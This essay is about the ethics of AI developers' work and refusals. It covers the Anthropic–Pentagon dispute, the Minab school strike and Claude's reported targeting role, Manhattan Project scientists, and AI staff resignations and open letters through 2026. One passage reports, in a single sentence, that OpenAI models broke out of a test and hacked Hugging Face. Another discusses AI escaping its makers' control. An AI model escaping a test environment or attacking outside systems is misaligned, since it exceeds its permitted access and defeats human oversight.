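Anthropic objected to only some military uses of Claude. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports that the armed forces were already using it to sort data and identify potential targets. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Vincent (2026) explains in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon insisted on using the software for "all lawful purposes". The Intercept (2026) traces the quarrel to a Wall Street Journal report that US forces had used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

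At the end of February 2026, after talks failed, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the government stop its contractors from using Claude. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

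Part of the Washington ruling bears on responsibility. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version once it was in use. If both points are right, Anthropic had a lot of power over what Claude would do for the military, but mostly before the military started using it, so its best chances to prevent misuse came when it trained the model and negotiated the contract.

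Staff at rival companies supported Anthropic. The Decoder reported that nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google published an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses, and that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The open letter eventually had nearly 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI still signed its own classified deal in February. Sam Altman has said he is confident that the contract prevents both uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal.

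In September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. He said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster. Anthropic's stand led the military to replace Claude with other companies' models, but there is no public evidence that it changed what the military did.

### The Minab school strike

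On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 students, and earlier Iranian figures were higher.

O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials speaking anonymously to journalists. They told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A fence had separated it from the base for about ten years, and satellite images showed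 a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, took their coordinates from that data.

There had been chances to catch the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that didn't connect to the official target database. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, citing CNN's sources, reports that for the sake of "expediency", senior commanders in a hurry to supply targets bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date.

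Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). With its help, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, so we can't infer from this pace how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Investigators found that Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to detect outdated intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

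Accounts of Claude's role differ. Military Times wrote that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder wrote that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. Officials told the paper that ordinary human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

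None of these reports shows that Claude had any part in choosing this school. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven proposed or ranked the building, whether any officer looked at a recent image of it, or whether Central Command carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind each target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI decided to attack a school.

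### Who could have prevented it?

The military bears the most responsibility on any of these accounts, because its agencies kept the data, its officers approved the strike, and several of them had a duty to check. How much blame the commanders deserve depends on which account is right. If they trusted a bad label, they were like the nurse with the mislabelled bottle, though they had much more reason to double-check. They deserve more blame if they ignored warnings to save time, because they then knowingly risked other people's lives.

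Anyone who helps an army attack targets faster can foresee that some of the targets will be mistakes, though nobody at Palantir or Anthropic could have foreseen this particular strike. US forces made such a mistake without AI in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had relied on outdated maps and the planners assumed that somebody at the agency had verified the site. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this sort of error.

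Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, and so don't get them. The school in Minab had its own website, and some targeting experts think an automatic comparison with public maps could flag such sites for a person to review. Palantir's engineers didn't have to wait for the military to ask for this. If they knew that users expected Maven to catch old data, they should either have made it do so or told users clearly that it couldn't. Nobody has established whether they did.

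At Anthropic, the people who agreed to let Claude be used in a targeting system bear more responsibility than those who trained it for general use, because they knew what the customer did and could set conditions. A researcher who made Claude better at mathematics contributed to whatever Claude did in Iran, but only in the same way as to millions of other tasks. By the measures of complicity that Lepora and Goodin propose, the researcher's blame would be slight. It grows if the researcher knows about the military contract and has some influence over it but never asks how the military is using the model.

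### Does not knowing excuse?

In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Dario Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he didn't know what role Claude or any other AI had played. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that he nevertheless thought the military's use of Claude hadn't violated Anthropic's policies. He said the principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it.

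The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used the model can't know whether that use obeyed the principle. Amodei might answer that he can be confident a human approved the strikes without knowing the details, because Central Command always requires it. But then he knows only that the rule exists, not that officers followed it. If they did follow it at Minab, it didn't help, because the officers who made the final decision apparently thought they were attacking a naval base. The rule stops a machine from firing on its own, but it doesn't ensure that the person approving a strike has the time or information to notice a mistake.

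Ignorance usually excuses people, except when it is their own fault. Clifford's shipowner was guilty because he had avoided finding out. Amodei's ignorance is different, since the military keeps its operations secret for reasons unrelated to him, and few people would want a software company to watch every strike. But a company that accepts classified work knows in advance that it won't be able to tell whether customers are following its rules. Google's employees predicted this problem in April, which is why they wanted the company to refuse all such work.

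That might be acceptable if it had good reason to trust the customer's own checks. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten positions and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a supplier who had asked about these checks before signing would have found little reason to trust them.

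A supplier can know something about how the military uses its model without watching every strike. It could ask the military to record what the model recommended and to let a few people with security clearance examine that record whenever a strike kills civilians. The Pentagon might refuse, but the supplier would learn something from the refusal. If the people who negotiated the contract never asked for anything like this, they are at fault for not knowing. An ordinary engineer has a much better excuse for not knowing, because they have no way to make the Pentagon answer.

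### Should company staff decide?

Many people think it isn't for Amodei, or Google's engineers, to set limits on a lawful military operation. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", quoted in Fox News' *Tech company at odds with Pentagon warns its AI possibly gained consciousness*. The serious argument behind this accusation is that Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. People who fear that a lab might use its technology to gain power over everyone else should be uneasy when a lab tells an army what it may do.

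Soldiers also need equipment that works. The majority in the Washington ruling worried about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Amodei accepts much of this. He told Bloomberg that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers", and he argued that a stronger American military would help deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

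But a company that declines to sell something isn't governing the country. The Pentagon could still buy from other companies, and within months it was using their models instead. This reply is weaker when there is only one supplier. Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to depend on a single model. While it did, Anthropic's refusal came closer to a veto. The democratic objection would therefore be strongest if one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, which is what many believers in the hinge expect.

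The objection also depends on elected representatives being able to see what the military is doing. Investigators submitted a first report on Minab in April, but Congress still hadn't received it in July, when about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to demand it. And it isn't always clear what is lawful. In April Trump threatened to bomb every bridge and power plant in Iran, which experts told the Washington Post would break international law. "All lawful purposes" is much less reassuring when the government interprets the law for itself and keeps the results secret, though that doesn't give an AI company a mandate to decide instead.

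Individual workers have a stronger claim to refuse than companies do. Many democracies that conscript soldiers still let conscientious objectors stay out of combat, and it would be strange to demand more from a programmer than from a conscript. If an engineer won't work on targeting software, the employer can still find someone else and the government can still fight the war. Refusal has to be open, though, because someone who secretly trained a model to fail in battle would decide for everybody, and soldiers who trusted the model might die.

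Having a right to refuse military work doesn't oblige an engineer to refuse it. An engineer who agrees with Amodei about Taiwan has a moral reason to do the work, and a duty to do it carefully and to say what the software can't do. Engineers can also refuse without claiming that they should control the army. When Kalinowski left OpenAI, she objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation. She wanted judges and accountable people to make those decisions, as do people who raise the democratic objection.

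## What did the makers of the atomic bomb think they owed the world?

Engineers who refuse military work today have predecessors in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Its leading scientists knew that their work could change history, and several wrote down what they thought they owed other people. One left, some protested, and most stayed until they had finished the bombs.

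### The reason for building it

Most of the scientists who later explained themselves had joined the project because they feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, hesitated longer. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he describes asking his old professor in Poland for advice in August 1939. The professor said he wouldn't work on such a weapon himself, but Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland. Rotblat decided that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and proposed the research to James Chadwick, who led the physicists at Liverpool.

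This argument assumed a race against Germany alone, so events could make it out of date. Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, early in 1944. He saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, and began to doubt that Germany could match them while losing a war. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat told the story this way in a 1985 essay, which the museum reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. In the interview he remembered Groves saying that subduing the Soviet Union was only one of the project's purposes.

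The remark shocked him, but he stayed for about eight more months. According to the interview, he decided to leave when Chadwick told him in October 1944 that the Germans weren't working on a bomb. (OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history page, puts the conversation in November.) When he asked to leave, the head of security produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland with secrets for the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented most of it. He still had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

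Rotblat's moral objections may not fully explain why he left. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) describes the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Chadwick wanted to remove the non-British members of his team because Groves was already quarrelling with Britain about French scientists on the project. In 1985, Rotblat warned readers that he was leaving out personal matters. The two accounts could both be right, since Rotblat could have chosen to leave for moral reasons even if Chadwick had diplomatic reasons to let him go.

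Rotblat's departure didn't slow the development of the bomb. It also couldn't make refusal easier for others, as Glover hoped refusals might, because Rotblat's colleagues didn't know he had refused anything.

Rotblat later wondered why so few others had left the project, and he recalled several answers. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat recalled that the majority had no scruples about the work and were happy to let other people decide how to use it.

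Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties at Los Alamos, had joined because of Germany too. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said he had done wrong by forgetting that this was his reason. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, it didn't occur to him to ask whether he should continue.

A colleague who reconsidered the work after Germany's defeat, and decided that ending the war with Japan was reason enough to continue, may have been wrong but didn't make Feynman's mistake. That mistake was easy to make, because Germany's defeat removed the original reason for the work without changing the work itself. Feynman still had the same problems to solve, the same friends around him, and a test only two months away. New reasons were also easy to find. For some people Japan had replaced Germany as the rival, and for Groves the Soviet Union had done so long before. A race can continue after the rival who started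 it has dropped out, which is a good reason to write down conditions for leaving before the work begins.

### Protests from Chicago

By the spring of 1945, the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago had finished much of its share of the work, and its scientists began to argue about what would happen next. James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they had a duty to speak because they belonged to a small group aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware." They added that scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, but that this discovery was too dangerous for that.

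The Franck Report of June 1945 urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives from many countries, before considering its use against Japan. The argument was mostly strategic. Other countries could catch up with America in three or four years, so America's safety would depend on an international agreement, and a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. If no agreement was possible, America would do better to reveal nothing and extend its lead. The report didn't rule out bombing Japan later, after an ultimatum and with the approval of other nations and the American public. Its forecast of three or four years was close, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

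Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to *The Franck Report* (2017), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report. The government's Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June that the army use the bomb without warning. When the scientists got permission to publish the report in 1946, the army's censors removed several passages with no technical content. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) deciphers one sentence they had crossed out especially thoroughly, which apparently said that other nations might come to see America as "a nascent Germany."

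Szilard had already tried to reach the president. *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) describes his visit to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes said Congress would want to see results from the two billion dollars it had spent. He also thought the bomb might make the Russians more manageable, while Szilard thought it would start an arms race with them.

In July Szilard turned from strategic arguments to a moral one. His first petition asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. The milder version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use them unless America had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider the moral responsibilities involved before deciding. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it. Howard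 Gest, a chemist at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed another version that asked for a demonstration of the bomb. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest counts about 150 signatures in the archives on three related petitions, 67 of them from Oak Ridge.

Szilard didn't expect to change the decision. In his covering letter of 4 July 1945, he pointed out that many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and didn't accept the excuse that protest would have achieved nothing. American scientists could protest at much less risk. He thought the public's ignorance made the scientists' responsibility greater, because only people on the project could object.

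Szilard recalled that Germans in the early 1930s had excused themselves from opposing the Nazis by asking what good it would do, when they would only lose their influence. He thought that Chicago's chemists, who were conspicuously missing from the first petition, reasoned in a similar way, because they cared only about whether the bomb would save more lives than it took. This was unfair to the chemists, since which choice will kill fewer people is a serious moral question, even if it isn't the only one. Szilard had a better case against people who stay silent to protect their influence, because they will never use it unless they have some idea of what they are saving it for.

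The petition got no further than the report. Franck and others would sign only if it went through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July. It passed to Groves, who kept it for a week, and reached Stimson's office on 1 August. An official filed it, and Truman never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. Szilard later wrote a story in which the Russians try him as a war criminal, and the prosecutor rejects the petition as a defence because Szilard should have known better than to let Groves deliver it.

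Compton had also ordered a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago. The largest group, 46%, wanted a "military demonstration in Japan", followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb. Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, added them to the 15% who wanted whatever use was militarily most effective, and later wrote that 61% had favoured using the bomb in a military setting. A magazine added the same 46% to those who preferred a demonstration in America, and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration. "Military demonstration" could have meant anything from an explosion over an empty bay to an attack on a city, so the poll doesn't show what most of the scientists wanted.

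### Oppenheimer's answer

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, served with Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi on the panel that advised the Interim Committee. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 16 June, acknowledged that scientists disagreed. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They recognised an obligation to help save American lives, but also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. They added that, as scientists, they had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

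This is a respectable view of what a scientist owes the world. In this view, scientists advise, elected leaders decide, and people whose work might prevent a bloody invasion have a duty to the soldiers who would fight in it. But Oppenheimer applied it unevenly. Edward Teller, another physicist at Los Alamos, had meant to collect signatures there for Szilard. *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recounts that Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Yet the panel had also made a political judgement when it preferred an attack to a demonstration. Its members could say they were answering a government request for their opinion, but that request gave other scientists no reason to keep quiet.

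In a 1947 lecture, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) said that physicists felt a "peculiarly intimate responsibility" for suggesting, supporting and largely achieving atomic weapons. In some crude sense, he said, "the physicists have known sin." But he didn't say that he should have refused to build the bomb or given different advice. A person can feel guilty about something they would do again, as Williams's traveller Jim might after shooting one captive to save nineteen. Oppenheimer also spread the guilt among thousands of people by speaking of "the physicists", when only four had sat on the panel. His sense of responsibility did affect his advice in 1949, when he opposed a rushed programme to build the hydrogen bomb. That opposition contributed to the loss of his security clearance in 1954.

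### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that a single explosion would kill everyone. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made the air around it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat nearby air and make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. But very hot air also loses energy rapidly as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it.

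Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, soon concluded that a bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than they thought likely. The margin was smallest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then planned could make the air nearly that hot. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

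The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959, and wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. Her account is weak evidence. She was writing seventeen years after the discussions, and Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no such figure. Bethe rejected the story in 1976, saying that the scientists had found ignition to be impossible, not merely improbable. The 1946 report compares amounts of energy and doesn't calculate a probability.

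In his memoir, Compton remembered a stricter rule, that the physicists must never build a bomb unless they could firmly conclude that it wouldn't ignite the air or the sea. He thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, more than 10% within a decade, is over 30,000 times Buck's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The physicists had a good theory of one possible accident, whereas Hubinger made a personal judgement about many accidents for which nobody has an equation. Compton's stricter rule gives a more useful comparison, because AI companies are going ahead without any firm conclusion that their future systems will be safe.

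Even the physicists may not have been justified in putting the odds as low as three in a million, because they could have made a mistake in the calculation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord points to the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

### Keeping knowledge back

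Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, concluded from Hiroshima that he should be careful whom he helped. When a researcher developing guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper, Wiener refused. The *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that scholars had traditionally given information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but that the bomb had shown this could have terrible consequences. He thought its makers had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it, and he didn't expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

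Wiener admitted that his refusal was mostly a protest, because the government owned the paper and the researcher could get it with enough effort. His main wartime report, on the mathematics of prediction, came out as a book in 1949.

Szilard's earlier efforts to keep research secret had more effect. He first applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret, which it did until 1949. In 1940 Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, a figure needed to plan a graphite reactor. Szilard recalled that Fermi lost his temper when asked to keep the figure secret, and agreed only after a senior colleague sided with Szilard. German physicists measured impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how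 much this delayed them, but Fermi's figure would have helped to correct their mistake.

Szilard's secret was worth keeping because very few people knew it and they cooperated. A lone researcher at an AI company is usually in Wiener's position, because colleagues already know the method. A company can keep a secret for longer, as Anthropic is trying to do with the causes of its faster research, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check what the company is doing.

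### How far does the comparison hold?

The scientists of the Manhattan Project worked for one government during a world war. They had a better excuse than most AI developers, because the rival they feared was Hitler. They also had less say, because only a few officials could decide how to use the bomb and Groves controlled access to them. An AI researcher may know the chief executive personally. But if Szilard had persuaded Truman, he would have stopped the only country that had a bomb, while a researcher who persuades one chief executive still has to worry about the other companies.

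Secrecy made protest much harder in 1945. Groves told people only what they needed for their own jobs, so most workers didn't know they were building a bomb and couldn't object to it. When Szilard asked Einstein for a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, he could tell Einstein only that there was trouble ahead. Hubinger, by contrast, said publicly that AI might kill everyone and kept his job. The Franck committee spoke because nobody else knew. That reason applies less well to the general danger of AI, but it still applies to what only a company's staff know.

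AI researchers are also freer to leave than the bomb's makers were, though leaving may cost them more money. Rotblat needed an intelligence officer's approval to go. But nobody at Los Alamos would have lost a fortune by resigning, and Szilard's salary in 1940 was $4,000 a year, perhaps $90,000 in today's money. Because AI researchers can resign at any time, they have more reason than Feynman did to ask why they are staying, but high pay also gives them more reason to avoid the question.

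The comparison is least reliable where AI might act against its makers' wishes. An atomic bomb did nothing until somebody dropped it, so the Chicago scientists could help to build it and still argue against its use. People who object to military uses of AI can do the same. But if the danger is that a system will escape control, training or running it may itself be the dangerous act, and there may be no later decision to petition about. That danger is more like the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which the physicists had to settle before the first test.

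Even in Chicago, the scientists protested very late. They wrote the Franck Report ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation, and dated their final petition the day after the first successful test. Groves couldn't have built the bomb without them in 1943, but by July 1945 he no longer needed most of them. As their models learn to do the research, AI researchers could lose their bargaining power in much the same way.

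## What can lab workers do when they object, and what has come of it?

AI researchers still have some bargaining power, and since 2023 they have used it in several ways. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or speak up and try to change it ("voice").

Hirschman was puzzled that Nigeria's railway stayed bad even though it was losing customers to lorries. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, had left first. The state covered the lost fares, so the railway's managers hardly noticed the loss. But the possibility of leaving can also give workers' objections more weight, because an employer listens more carefully to people who might leave and would be hard to replace.

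Hirschman also saw that some things are impossible to leave completely. Parents who move their child from a bad state school to a private one still live among the people the state school taught. A researcher who resigns from a lab also still lives in the same world as its models. Hirschman thought that for people in this position, the real choice is whether to speak from inside or from outside.

### Resignations

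Some lab workers leave so they can speak more freely. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very capable AI, wanted more freedom to say what he thought.

In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He meant a series of connected crises, including AI and bioterrorism, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He was proud of his work at the company, but had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He hoped to study poetry after leaving.

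Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God. She feared that advertising based on these conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.

Hitzig objected to something specific, but there is no public sign that her resignation changed OpenAI's plans. Sharma made no specific request, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a response. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

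Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Reports differ on whether he announced his resignation on a Monday (Nolan), a Tuesday (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*) or a Wednesday (Rediff, 2026, *Former Anthropic Researcher Alleges AI Firms Are 'Gambling With Our Lives'*). *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), dates his first post to the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, which was a Tuesday in California and already Wednesday in India, where Rediff is based.

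Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they needed to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He rejected that argument, calling it an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat, in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish. He argued that people should be extraordinarily confident that they have no better option before they rush to solve alignment during a race.

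A researcher who left Anthropic over fears of "uncontrolled" AI told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of work unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together. He was hopeful. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he thought this warning had made it easier for American labs to agree on a pace. He thought preventing a global race would be harder and might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

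Coxon ended with an appeal to researchers at his own lab and others. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He said they could stay quiet and tell themselves it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. He didn't tell them to resign. Researchers can make demands more easily while their employer still needs them.

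Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and paddo counted 169 million views by 13 September. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what he said and stayed at Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though paddo noted that Amodei also published a plan to keep building. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown the same month, and that Altman and Musk agreed with him.

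The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but in July Amodei had already publicly supported preparing for a slowdown. Coxon also wanted the labs to reach an agreement. Without one, three executives who each think everyone should slow down can still wait indefinitely for the others to start.

### Acting together

OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days. Three board members who had focused on safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

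No other staff protest at a frontier lab has succeeded so quickly or so completely. The staff had help from Microsoft and other investors, who also wanted Altman back, but OpenAI could hardly have continued without its employees. They used this power against the board, whose job was to restrain the company. They had reasons other than indifference to safety. The board had barely explained its decision, and the employees had money at stake, since many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

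The next dispute was about what former employees could say. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In May, after the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise. This is one of the clearest cases of an individual's refusal helping to change a lab's policy. It worked largely because the policy looked terrible once it was public and OpenAI gave up little by dropping it.

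As Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*, the fallout continued into June, when eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other methods had failed.

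Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The complaint is fair for readers who want to judge the danger themselves, but the signatories could not easily give details when their main grievance was that confidentiality agreements stopped them. The letter may have had more effect on lawmakers than on the companies. Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, connects the protections California passed fifteen months after the letter with concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

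In July 2026 a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories wanted the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Such tools might include a way for one country to check that another had stopped training a model.

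The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. As Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they wanted a way to do so in case the technology advanced faster than the people building it could keep up with. Metz and Ghaffary's report, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, was nevertheless headlined as a call for the government to pace the technology's growth.

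The number of signatures depends on the date:

- On the afternoon of 28 July there were more than 1,100, and Stan counted 1,134 that night.
- The statement's website showed 1,171 shortly afterwards.
- Mowshowitz counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which he published the day after the launch.
- By 9 September there were more than 1,300, according to Nolan.
- Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, later gave a figure of 1,386, including herself.

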